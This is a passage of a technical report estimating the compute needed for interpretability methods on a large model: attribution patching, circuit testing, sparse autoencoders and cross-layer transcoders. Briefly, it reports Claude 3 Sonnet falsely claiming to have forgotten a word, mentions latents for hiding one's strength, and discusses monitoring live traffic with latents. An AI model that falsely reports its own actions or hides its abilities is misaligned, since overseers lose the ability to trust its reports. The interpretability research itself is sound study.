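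Little has been published on this. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tests models of up to 9 billion parameters, and each experiment fits on a single GPU. Exact patching needs only forward passes, which the engines that serve models to users already run well. An outside group that wants to screen the heads and experts of a trillion-parameter model on a few dozen prompts might therefore do better to pay the $3 per prompt for exact patching than to set up gradients across 32 chips. Exact patching is too expensive for screening neurons or connections this way.

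### Where the estimates go wrong

*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies two situations in which attribution patching misses components that matter. One is saturated attention. Suppose a head divides its attention between two earlier tokens, and the first token's score is 10 points higher. The first token then gets 99.995% of the attention, and the gradient of that share is only 0.000045 per point of score. A patch that lowers the score by 20 points moves almost all the attention to the other token, but the gradient predicts a shift of 0.0009, about a thousand times too small.

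Attribution patching can also miss a component whose direct and indirect effects largely cancel. Suppose a component raises the logit difference by 5 directly and lowers it by 4 through a later layer, for a true effect of 1. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is −5, an error of 25%, the estimated total effect is zero.

AtP\*, the improved method from Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, recalculates the attention weights exactly for patched queries and keys. It also repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, so that opposing parts of a component's effect can't cancel in every pass. On the reference model, 61 backward passes take about 8e15 FLOP, or 16 seconds on one H100, which is still about 200 times less than patching every component. They also give a way to bound the probability that AtP\* has missed something.

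Zhang and Wang instead add the next term of the Taylor expansion:

M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The Hessian, H, describes how the gradient changes with the activation. They found that most of the error comes from how later layers respond to the patch, and that the curvature of the component's own activation function hardly predicts the error. A second backward pass gives Hδ without computing all of H. On Pythia-410M, a small open model, the extra pass raised the time per prompt from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds, or 2.8 times as long.

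Making the correction in five smaller steps takes more passes but is usually more accurate. The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. "Names" means tasks like the Maria and Tom example, and "facts" means completing factual statements.

| | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
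| GPT-2 Small, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The correction works well on names in two of the models. It hardly helps with facts, and on Pythia-410M a single step makes the estimates much worse.

The 2.8 figure is also for a single calculation that covers all components together, which mixes each component's own second-order term with its interactions with all the others. Separating them exactly takes a gradient calculation for each component, which requires more compute than patching it. The integrated-gradients baseline in Zhang and Wang's comparison also handles heads separately, and it needs about 25 GPU-days per task on Llama-3.1-8B, at least 20 times the compute of patching those heads exactly. EAP-IG avoids this by moving all components at once,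 but its scores then include interactions too.

Researchers can save compute by exactly patching only a few components and using the results to gauge how wrong the attribution patching estimates are. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) does this with a method called Guided-AP. On a single prompt, the errors for many neurons tend to have the same sign, so Guided-AP patches a small sample and shifts all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error. It uses the rest of its 256 measurements per layer on the neurons with the largest estimated effects.

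On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17–26% compared with using the same time only to check the largest estimates. On Qwen3-32B, where 256 neurons are 1% of a layer, the reduction was 14–18%. For the reference model, 256 measurements in each of 61 layers would take 1e18 FLOP per prompt, or a little over half an H100-hour, compared with 1,700 H100-hours to patch all the routed experts' neurons.

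Guided-AP can also estimate each component's typical error from earlier prompts and use it to correct averages over later ones. This correction cut the error of the averages by 75–79% on factual statements but raised it by 52% on the names task in one of the two models. Where the correction helps, it saves compute overall only after an estimated 500 to 2,700 prompts.

All the models in these tests are dense. In a mixture-of-experts model, a patch can also change which experts a later router selects, and a gradient can't capture that abrupt switch. Attribution patching probably misses some effects in the reference model for this reason. Running a few hundred exact patches to find out how many would take little compute.

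### Checking the circuit

A list of high-scoring connections is only a candidate circuit. To test it, researchers keep the circuit's connections at their clean values, replace everything else with values from the corrupted prompt, and see how much of the behaviour survives. The usual score, faithfulness, is

(M of the circuit − M on the corrupted prompt) / (M on the clean prompt − M on the corrupted prompt)

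A score of 1 means the circuit reproduces the full model's result, and 0 means it does no better than the model on the corrupted prompt.

Comparing a circuit with a known one is a poor substitute for this test. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components researchers had found by hand for the names task, and measured its faithfulness at 0%. On another task, EAP's circuit did badly, probably because it lacked one crucial connection, into the first MLP.

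Testing the circuits that EAP finds can take longer than finding them. Zhang and Wang timed EAP at 1.6 seconds for 100 examples on GPT-2 Small and 5.9 seconds on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. Testing circuits of ten different sizes took another 12–24 minutes, mostly because the benchmark software reloads the model for each size. This reloading can be avoided, and would have to be on a model with 2.1 TB of weights. The difference in arithmetic alone is smaller. Testing ten circuit sizes on 100 prompts of 1,000 tokens takes at least 6.4e16 FLOP on the reference model, 2.5 times as much as the attribution passes for the same prompts.

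The score becomes unstable on realistic questions. In one of Wu and Barez's examples, from a multiple-choice exam, the full model did almost as badly on the clean prompt as on the corrupted one. This made the score's denominator tiny, so a circuit that behaved quite differently from the model scored 2.15. Wu and Barez propose a version that penalises deviations in either direction and stays between 0 and 1.

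By that measure, ordinary EAP-IG needed about half of all connections in Llama-3.2-1B to reach 0.6 on exam questions. Wu and Barez then ran it on each question and nine paraphrases, tested all ten circuits and kept the best. This reached 0.6 with 1.3% of the connections but raised the time per question from 9.5 to 132 seconds. Picking the best of ten probably doesn't explain the improvement by itself, because the best of ten random circuits of that size scored only about 0.2 on the exam category where they tried it.

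A faithful circuit may still reveal little about the task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks from five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. When they used EAP-IG to find circuits of whole attention heads and MLPs, disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. Circuits of individual neurons were specific to their task, but on average few of the neurons recurred from one example to the next.

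The choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. On the same task, circuits from EAP-IG and RelP, another gradient method, had an overlap of 0.23 (1 means identical), while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Basing a safety claim on one circuit from one method would be unwise, and these methods need little enough compute that running several is practical.

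Different corrupted prompts can also lead to different circuits. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoid using a corrupted prompt and instead look for directions shared by the gradients of paraphrased prompts. Their method did about as well as the EAP family or better on GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. However, it stores a full set of weight gradients for each of the task's examples, which could take up to 21 TB for ten examples on the reference model.

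### Which circuit questions no budget can answer

Researchers want the smallest circuit that works, because unnecessary parts make a circuit harder to understand. Published circuits don't always meet this standard. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tested six of them for preserved behaviour, localisation and minimality. The ones discovered in trained transformers passed to varying degrees. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* shows that a circuit can pass the common tests for being faithful, complete and minimal while containing a smaller circuit that also passes.

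Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, prove that this difficulty lies in the problem itself, not only in current algorithms. For MLP networks, it is NP-hard to find the smallest circuit that reproduces the output on even a single input, or the smallest set of components whose removal or patching changes the output. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, any algorithm that always succeeds must take time that grows faster than any polynomial in network size. Requiring the circuit to work on every input makes the problem harder still. Accepting an approximately smallest circuit doesn't make the problem tractable in general, as Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) had already argued in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*.

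A brute-force search that tests every pair of components in the reference model on one prompt takes 2.3e22 FLOP, under 1% of the model's training compute. Testing every set of three takes 2e26 FLOP, or 70 times the training compute. There are about 1e70 sets of 20. A better search could skip most of them, and hardness proofs concern the worst case, so trained networks may well be easier. But even an analyst who found the smallest circuit would have no generally tractable way to prove it was the smallest.

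Circuits that meet weaker standards of minimality take much less compute to find. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of minimality. A cardinally minimal circuit is the smallest one that works, and a subset-minimal circuit contains no smaller circuit that works. A locally minimal circuit stops working if any single component is removed, although it might still work if two are removed together. A quasi-minimal circuit has at least one component whose removal stops it working.

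Adolfi and colleagues show that a quasi-minimal circuit is easy to find for a given input. The analyst can put the components in any order and remove them from the front. Because the circuit works with every component present and fails with all of them removed, at least one removal in the sequence must break it. Binary search finds such a point among 27,005 components in about 15 runs, or two seconds on one H100. However, the resulting circuit may be nearly the whole model.

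Local minimality is more useful and still feasible. The analyst tries removing each component in turn and repeats the sweep until no more can be removed. In the worst case, each sweep removes only one component, which adds up to 3.6e8 runs, or 13,000 H100-hours for one prompt. If a handful of sweeps were enough, the search would take a few H100-hours.

In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) avoids the search by using "soft" circuits, which score each connection's individual importance without deciding which connections to include. These are the scores that patching measures and EAP estimates, so the compute they need depends only on the number of connections. However, they can't show whether a set of components works together. If either of two heads can do a job alone, patching one changes nothing, and both get a score of zero.

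## Training a sparse dictionary on one layer

Researchers train a sparse dictionary, a second network, to split a layer's activations into many directions, hoping that each direction stands for one recognisable concept. The method is meant to find concepts that nobody thought to label, which probes can't do. It is also meant to separate the unrelated things that a single neuron often responds to. Patching needs no labels either, but it only finds heads, experts or neurons. A wide dictionary can have more parameters than the model uses to process a token, and training one takes a noticeable share of the compute used to train the model.

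### How a sparse autoencoder works

The reference model's residual stream has 7,168 dimensions, but the model presumably keeps track of far more than 7,168 concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, it can do so because a space that large has room for a huge number of almost perpendicular directions. These interfere little with one another as long as only a few are in use at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that tries to recover those directions. For an activation x, it computes

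z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The encoder, W_enc, gives each of n latents a score. TopK keeps the k highest scores, often 32, and sets the rest to zero. The decoder, W_dec, holds one direction of length d for each latent. It multiplies the direction of each remaining latent by that latent's score, then sums the results and adds a learned offset b to produce x̂, an approximation of x. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error ‖x − x̂‖².

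Earlier SAEs used ReLU, which only sets negative scores to zero, and added a penalty on the sum of the scores to keep most latents off. The penalty also shrinks the scores of the latents that should be on. JumpReLU avoids this by leaving scores above a learned threshold unchanged and setting the rest to zero, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope dictionaries use JumpReLU (*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, 2025).

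The encoder and decoder have n × d weights each. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token, the same rule as for language models, so T tokens take

6 × 2nd × T = 12ndT

Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024) use the same count in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*. Running the model to produce the activations adds at most 2N per token, and less if the pass stops at the layer under study.

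The formula agrees reasonably well with practice on small runs. The SAEs in *Aligned Training* (2026) have up to 65,000 latents and train on 50 million tokens. For the widest one on Gemma 2 2B, where d is 2,304, the formula gives three minutes on one H100 to train the SAE and about seven to run the model, or about ten in total. The paper reports about 13 minutes per run.

### OpenAI's run on GPT-4

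Most estimates of how this cost grows trace back to *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024). The OpenAI team trained SAEs on GPT-2 Small and on a series of models with GPT-4's architecture, including GPT-4 itself. For the GPT-4 series, they used a layer five sixths of the way through each model and ran the models on 64-token pieces of text, which they suspect are too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

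"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" first reports the lowest error reached at a given compute budget, as scaling studies of language models do. But it describes this as a doubtful target for a sparse autoencoder (SAE), because researchers want the latents and have little use for the reconstruction. It therefore also reports results for SAEs trained until the error stopped falling. The number of tokens this took grew as about n^0.6 on GPT-2 Small and n^0.65 on GPT-4, where n is the number of latents.

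Compute is proportional to latents times tokens (n × T), so it grows as n^1.6 to n^1.65, and ten times as many latents take 40 to 45 times the compute. This estimate is probably too low for very wide dictionaries. If tokens keep growing more slowly than latents, each latent has fewer examples to learn from, so Gao and colleagues expect the trend to stop holding at some point. If tokens had to grow in proportion to latents, ten times as many latents would take 100 times the compute.

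They also fitted a formula for the error at convergence on GPT-4, as a share of the variance in the activations. With 32 active latents it reduces to

error ≈ 0.20 + 1.49 × n^−0.163

The error is about 30% with 16 million latents and about 27% with 160 million. Adding latents cannot bring it below 20% unless more of them are active at once. Halving the error above 20% takes about 70 times as many latents and over 1,000 times the compute.

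With the number of active latents fixed, larger models need wider dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error falls more slowly as the dictionary widens. Kimi K3 is as wide as K2, so training an SAE with the same n and T takes the same compute on both, but the one on K3 would probably leave more of the activations unexplained.

The largest SAE had 16 million latents and trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. It did not converge because the team ran out of compute. To see how much the SAE missed, they replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured the model's loss when predicting text. This loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

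The same SAE scores 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from setting the activations to zero. Zeroing the residual stream is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well, which is why Gao and colleagues prefer to express the damage in terms of compute.

### The same run on the reference model

With 16 million latents, 40 billion tokens and d = 7,168, the SAE takes

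12 × 1.6e7 × 7,168 × 4e10 = 5.5e22 FLOP

Training the dictionary takes 1.8% as much compute as training the reference model, or about 31,000 H100-hours. Running the model adds 2.6e21 FLOP, less than 5% more. The dictionary has 229 billion parameters, seven times as many as the model uses per token.

The table gives the compute needed at other widths, including the forward passes. It scales the 40 billion tokens by n^0.65. These token budgets may all be too low, because the GPT-4 run did not converge.

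| Latents | Tokens | FLOP | Share of the model's training | Cost at $3 per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65,000 | 1.1 billion | 7.7e19 | 0.003% | $130 |
| 1 million | 6.6 billion | 9.9e20 | 0.03% | $1,650 |
| 16 million | 40 billion | 5.8e22 | 1.9% | $96,000 |
| 1 billion | 590 billion | 5.1e25 | 1,700% | $85 million |

Running the model takes more compute than training the dictionary until the dictionary reaches about 740,000 latents. Above that size, training the dictionary takes more, and its share of the total keeps growing as latents are added.

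Anthropic's experience suggests that a complete dictionary would need at least a billion latents. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Sonnet could name every London borough when asked, but in the largest dictionary the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them.

They then took 100–200 concepts in each of four categories, such as chemical elements and cities, and compared how often each one appeared in the text with whether it had its own latent. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. By that rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working latents. Such a concept would have appeared about 15,000 times during the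 reference model's training, which is plenty for the model to learn it.

A dictionary can represent a concept without a latent dedicated to it. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Even so, Templeton and colleagues think they probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than Sonnet has. They expect that finding them all, in every layer, would take much more compute than training the model did. The last row of the table supports this expectation, since a single layer already takes 17 times the training compute.

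### Running a dictionary after training

The encoder has to score every latent to find which ones are active on a token, which takes 2 × n × d FLOP for n latents and a layer of width d. With 16 million latents on the reference model, that is 2.3e11 FLOP, or 3.6 times the model's own forward pass. At a trillion tokens a day, the encoder would need 127,000 H100-hours a day, or $380,000, on top of the 36,000 H100-hours for the model itself. Developers are unlikely to run a dictionary this wide on all their traffic. To add only 1% to the compute of the forward pass, an encoder can have at most about 45,000 latents.

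For research, the cost hardly matters. Running the 16-million-latent encoder over 10 million tokens takes about 1.3 H100-hours, or $4.

Monitoring can also take little compute if the developer knows which latents to watch. Scoring one latent means multiplying the activation by one row of the encoder, which takes no more compute than a linear probe. TopK complicates this because whether a latent makes the top k depends on the scores of all the others. Gao and colleagues found they could replace TopK with a fixed threshold after training. The swap did not worsen the reconstruction in SAEs trained for more than one value of k at once.

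### Ways to cut the training cost

Most of the 12nd FLOP are unnecessary. Only k latents are active on a token, so the decoder and all the gradients involve only a tiny part of the weights. Gao and colleagues wrote GPU routines, called kernels, that skip the rest. The encoder's forward pass still uses every weight and takes 2nd FLOP, so the saving approaches a factor of six. On the reference model, the 16-million-latent run would drop from 5.8e22 to 1.2e22 FLOP, including the model's own forward passes. That is 0.4% of training compute, or about $20,000.

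The kernels don't change the result, but they take engineering work, and so does spreading the dictionary over many chips. OpenAI's largest SAE was split 512 ways. In a batch of 131,072 tokens, the encoder's scores for its 16 million latents alone take up 4.2 TB at 2 bytes each.

Switch SAEs reduce the compute needed for the remaining encoder pass. Mudide and colleagues divide the dictionary into N smaller SAEs and add a router that sends each activation to one of them, as in a mixture-of-experts model. This cuts compute per token by a factor of N, but the dictionary has to be wider to reach the same error, so the actual saving is smaller, around tenfold in their experiments on GPT-2 Small. If the same saving held on the reference model, the SAE's part of the 16-million-latent run would take 5.5e21 FLOP even without sparse kernels.

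The dictionary has to be wider because several of the small SAEs often learn the same latent. In Switch SAEs, 5% to 10% of the latents were near-copies of another latent, compared with almost none in an ordinary SAE. Mudide and colleagues did not test whether these copies interfere with steering or circuit analysis. Switch SAEs also did noticeably worse on the outputs of attention and MLP layers than on the residual stream.

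A Switch SAE also takes less compute to run. With 64 parts, a 16-million-latent encoder would add 6% to the compute of the reference model's forward pass instead of 360%. That would make wide dictionaries much closer to practical for live traffic, if the method works at that size. The largest model in the experiments was Gemma 2 2B.

Using the same activations repeatedly also saves storage. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, trained SAEs with 16,000 to 128,000 latents on Llama-3.1 8B, varying how many of the activations were new and how many were repeats. Beyond a certain number of distinct activations, adding more barely improved the reconstruction. With a budget of 1.28 billion tokens, 20 million distinct activations were enough for 16,000 latents, which cut storage by a factor of 64. For 128,000 latents, 160 million were enough, which cut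 storage by a factor of 8.

These figures work out to roughly 1,200 distinct activations per latent, so the saving shrinks as dictionaries widen. On the reference model, a 65,000-latent SAE could train on 80 million distinct activations instead of 1.1 billion, which cuts the total cost from $130 to about $20. A 16-million-latent SAE would need about 20 billion distinct activations instead of 40 billion. That halves the storage to around 290 TB but saves only 2% of the compute, or 11% with sparse kernels. The estimate for the larger SAE is a long extrapolation, because its dictionary is over a hundred times wider than any tested.

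Repeating data also loses rare concepts. A concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens has a 45% chance of never appearing among 80 million activations, if they are independent samples. A dictionary with 65,000 latents would be unlikely to have one for that concept anyway.

### A million latents on one chip

Memory also limits the width of a dictionary. Training an SAE with Adam, the usual optimizer, requires storing four numbers per weight: the weight itself, its gradient and two running averages. At 4 bytes per number, that is 16 bytes per weight, so an SAE with 16 million latents on the reference model needs 3.7 TB, the memory of 46 H100s. Storing the weight and gradient in 2 bytes each and the averages in 1 byte each reduces this to 1.4 TB, or 18 H100s.

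chanind-goodfire, in *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, a post from the interpretability company Goodfire, tested eleven such combinations. Storing the weights and doing the multiplications at lower precision had almost no effect on quality. Storing the averages in 1 byte did no measurable harm on a standard probing benchmark, but it made the error on rare, unusually large activations 23 times as high as at full precision. Such activations occur at the start of every sequence.

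Stochastic rounding avoids most of that damage. Ordinary rounding can erase small updates every time, whereas stochastic rounding goes up or down at random so that the average is correct. It reduced the error to about twice the full-precision level and made each step only 1.6% slower. SAEs with learned thresholds, like JumpReLU, had a separate problem. At lower precision, the number of active latents per token rose from 17 to 70, and this wasn't visible in the training loss. In a single short run, keeping only the averages for the thresholds at full precision largely fixed the problem.

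An SAE with 1,048,576 latents fits on one H100 alongside Gemma 2 2B if the averages are stored in 1 byte each and some intermediate results are recomputed instead of stored. The test ran for 200 steps, and the post reports quality measurements only up to half that many latents. Memory for the weights grows with n × d, so at the reference model's width the same chip would hold roughly a third as many latents, and the model would need 32 separate chips.

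The timings also suggest that SAE training runs at less than half of peak speed. At half of peak, the 12ndT formula predicts 0.24 seconds for a step with a million latents, but the step took about 0.8. Recomputing results accounts for some of the difference, but a quarter-million-latent SAE without recomputation still took twice as long as the formula predicts. A cautious estimate for training the dictionary would therefore be two to three times the H100-hours given above.

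Tuning multiplies the compute needed again, because the best number of active latents isn't known in advance and each setting normally needs its own SAE. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) avoids the separate runs by training one SAE that works at several settings. The study used a billion tokens per SAE and took about 20 H100-days, or $1,400.

### Dead latents and crowded ones

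Some latents stop firing during training and never recover. Researchers usually call a latent dead if it stays off for 10 million tokens. In Anthropic's 2024 run, about 2% of latents were dead in the 1-million dictionary, 35% in the 4-million one and 65% in the 34-million one, which left about 12 million alive in the largest. A dead latent takes as much encoder compute as a live one, so by the end of training, nearly two thirds of the largest dictionary's encoder compute was spent on dead latents.

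Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead when they did nothing to prevent it. With two changes, 7% were dead in their 16-million-latent SAE. They initialized each latent's encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction, and they added a second loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones fail to reconstruct. This loss adds about 10% to the compute needed for training.

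This remedy conflicts with the search for rare concepts. A latent that correctly fires once in a billion tokens counts as dead under the 10-million-token rule, and the second loss would keep training it to represent something else. A billion-latent dictionary would need at least a window longer than 10 million tokens.

Live latents can be wasteful too. Anthropic's smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. Some of the extra latents mark useful distinctions, but an SAE can also lower its error by splitting one concept into finer pieces.

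Suppose a model represents a concept as a curved shape, or manifold, such as a circle, instead of a single direction. An SAE can cover the circle with dozens of latents, each active on a short arc and each reducing the error a little. If the concept is common, adding these latents may reduce the total error more than giving a latent to a rare concept would. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) works out when this becomes a serious problem.

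In their model, the frequency of the i-th most common concept is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the error on each concept falls as m^−β when it has m latents. If β is larger than α, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to the number of latents, n. If β is smaller, it grows only as

n^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, an SAE with ten times as many latents finds five times as many concepts. The yield was much lower in one simulation, where a single very common manifold took up nearly all of the 100 million latents and the SAE found only 3 million concepts.

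Whether real SAEs behave this way is unclear, but the worst case looks unlikely. Michaud and colleagues estimate from how often latents fire in Gemma Scope that α is between 0.5 and 0.7. On artificial hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, they measured a β of about 0.05, which is low enough to produce the worst case. But when they also let the strength of the activation vary, as it seems to in real models, the SAE stopped adding latents at about two per dimension. If latents were crowding onto manifolds, many should also point in nearly the same direction as a neighbour, and few of the Gemma Scope latents do.

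### Whether lower error means more useful latents

Reconstruction error is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how well an SAE explains a model's activations. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one latent active at a time could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving each possible activation its own latent, and would explain nothing. They therefore tested SAEs on GPT-2 Small in other ways, such as checking whether any single latent matched a known concept in 61 classification tasks. Wider SAEs generally did better, but on GPT-4 many latents still fired on text that didn't fit any one concept.

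The Goodfire results are less encouraging. Average AUROC on 113 classification tasks stayed between 0.775 and 0.792 across SAEs with 32,768 to 524,288 latents and an eightfold range of training data. The sixteenfold increase in latents made no detectable difference to this score, while the error on rare, large activations tended to rise with width. A probe on the raw activations scored 0.926, but it could use all 2,304 numbers while the SAE probes used at most five latents, so the gap doesn't mean that the SAEs had lost the information.

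One explanation that fits both this and Anthropic's frequency rule is that benchmarks mostly test common concepts, which a small dictionary already has, while extra latents go to rarer ones. For detecting a common, known concept, a probe would usually work better than a dictionary with 16 million latents. A wide dictionary makes sense for finding rare concepts that nobody thought to look for. Even then, training a smaller one on text from a single field, where those concepts are less rare, may take less compute.

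Templeton and colleagues made a discovery of this kind after they asked Sonnet to forget a word and it falsely claimed to have done so. Among the active latents, they noticed one for internal conflict, which they had not thought to look for. When they raised it to twice its normal maximum, Sonnet revealed the word and said that it couldn't really forget. The latent came from the 1-million-latent dictionary, the smallest of the three, and a dictionary that wide would cost about $1,650 on the reference model. However, the latents they describe for biological weapons and for hiding one's strength came from the 34-million-latent dictionary.

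They also tried to steer the model with vectors built from the same few examples they had used to find the latents. This usually failed, even where steering with the latent worked. The vectors might have worked better with hundreds of examples, but with a dictionary, researchers don't have to collect examples for every new concept.

A more basic worry is that two SAEs trained on the same data can learn quite different latents if they start from different random weights. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond SAEs*, using artificial activations built from known directions. With 3,072 directions in 768 dimensions, a TopK SAE recovered them almost perfectly, with an average similarity of 0.98 out of 1. With 12,288 directions, the similarity fell to 0.18. Recovery also got worse when some directions were much rarer than others, as concepts are in real text. Directions in real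 activations may well be easier to recover than random ones, given how many sensible latents researchers have found. Still, the 16-million-latent dictionary has over 2,000 latents per dimension, far more than the 16 directions per dimension in the hardest of these tests.

Choi and colleagues solve the problem on artificial data by dropping the encoder and searching for the best combination of latents separately for each activation. On real vision and language models, the resulting dictionaries were 17.6% more consistent between runs than the average of six kinds of SAE. But each step of the search takes about as much compute as an encoder pass. If the search took 50 steps, a 16-million-latent dictionary would need at least 4.6e23 FLOP on the reference model, or 15% of its training compute. Training an ordinary SAE twice with different random weights, and trusting only the latents that appear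 both times, would take far less compute, at most twice that of training one SAE.

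## Covering every layer: dictionary suites, cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

A dictionary on one layer can show that a model represents a concept there, but not how the concept arose or what later layers do with it. Researchers need dictionaries on every layer to follow a computation from the prompt to the answer. They can train a separate dictionary for each layer or one large network that covers all the layers, but the single network takes far more compute per latent.

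### A separate dictionary for each layer

Google DeepMind took the first route with two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total. Most layers have SAEs on the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP and the residual stream after the layer. The SAEs that cover every layer have 16,000 to 131,000 latents each and were trained on 4 or 8 billion tokens.

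Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* project (2024) used over 20% of the compute that went into training OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020). GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so 20% is 6.3e22 FLOP, or about 35,000 H100-hours. Google DeepMind's announcement puts the project at about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B. That comparison leaves out the compute a larger model used to generate the labels that Gemma learned from.

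Most of this compute went into training extra versions of each SAE. The team trained about five versions of each, with different numbers of active latents, for a total of over 2,000 SAEs. Applying the 12ndT formula to the sizes they list gives 1.2e22 FLOP for one version of each SAE and 5.9e22 for five, which is close to the reported total. Covering every layer and site once therefore took about 3% of the 9B model's training compute.

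The follow-up release covers five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that it involved storing about 110 PB of data and training over a trillion dictionary parameters. But the dictionaries that cover every layer have at most about 262,000 latents. The technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), lists million-latent SAEs for only four layers of each model.

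Training 61 SAEs on the reference model, with 262,000 latents per layer and 8 billion tokens, would take 1.2e22 FLOP, including the model's forward passes. That is only 0.4% of the model's training compute and would cost about $19,000.

Wide dictionaries are another matter. An SAE with 16 million latents takes 5.5e22 FLOP at one layer, so 61 of them take

61 × 5.5e22 = 3.4e24 FLOP

which is more than the 3e24 that went into training the model. With ideal sparse kernels, which skip the work on inactive latents, the total falls to 5.6e23 FLOP, or about a fifth of training compute. The model's own forward passes add very little because all 61 SAEs can share them.

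For small models, tuning can take more compute than training on every layer. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that training five transcoders on all layers of Gemma 3 4B took about 140 hours on an H200 (an H100 with more memory), while the experiments and sweeps on a single layer took about 300 hours. A transcoder imitates an MLP and is as large as an SAE with the same number of latents.

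### Storing activations or recomputing them

Lieberum and colleagues stored about 20 PiB (23 PB) of activations. They estimate that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than rerunning the model once. Having the activations stored also let them retrain an SAE whenever they wanted to change a setting. The disks had to be fast, because training one SAE on the 9B model without delays requires reading more than 1 GiB per second.

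For an outside group that rents storage, recomputing activations can be cheaper than storing them. At an assumed $20 per TB per month, storing the reference model's activations for 40 billion tokens (35 PB over all layers) costs $700,000 a month, while recomputing them costs about $4,300.

61 dictionaries can share a forward pass only if they train at the same time. Holding them all at once, with 16 million latents each, would take about 1,100 H100s even at reduced precision. Training them one after another takes far fewer chips but up to 61 runs of the model, which adds at most $260,000, still less than the cost of renting storage for two weeks.

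### How cross-layer transcoders work

Separate SAEs show which concepts are present at each layer, but they don't replace the computation that turns one layer's concepts into the next layer's. A transcoder replaces that computation by predicting an MLP's output from its input, using a few active latents. An analyst can then swap the transcoder in for the MLP and follow the computation latent by latent.

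One transcoder per layer still gives a cluttered picture, because models often keep strengthening the same information over many layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt asking for the country whose capital is Copenhagen. With per-layer transcoders, one path through the model consisted of seven Copenhagen latents in a row, each activating the next.

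A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can replace such a chain with a single latent. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer, then writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, with a separate decoder direction for each. The reconstruction of layer ℓ's MLP output is therefore

ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) a_ℓ′, summed over all layers ℓ′ up to ℓ

where a_ℓ′ holds the latents that read from layer ℓ′. Training minimises the error over all layers at once.

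The extra decoders make CLTs expensive. In a model with L layers, a latent in the first layer needs L decoder directions and a latent in the last layer needs one, so the average is (L + 1)/2, or roughly L/2. Adding the encoder, a CLT with n latents in total has about n × d × (1 + L/2) parameters. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training it on T tokens takes

6 × n × d × (1 + L/2) × T

If the number of latents per layer stays fixed, the total number of latents also grows with the number of layers, L, and both parameters and compute grow with L².

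The formula agrees well with the estimates that Ameisen and colleagues published for Gemma 2. For the 2B model (26 layers, d = 2,304), with 2 million latents and 1 billion tokens, they estimate 3.8e20 FLOP, or 210 H100-hours, and the formula gives 3.9e20 FLOP. For the 9B model (42 layers, d = 3,584), with 5 million latents and 3 billion tokens, they estimate 6.9e21 FLOP, or 3,844 H100-hours, and the formula gives 7.1e21 FLOP.

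Their largest CLT had 30 million latents and trained on about 16 billion tokens of activations from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The same CLT on the reference model would take

6 × 3e7 × 7,168 × 31.5 × 1.6e10 = 6.5e23 FLOP

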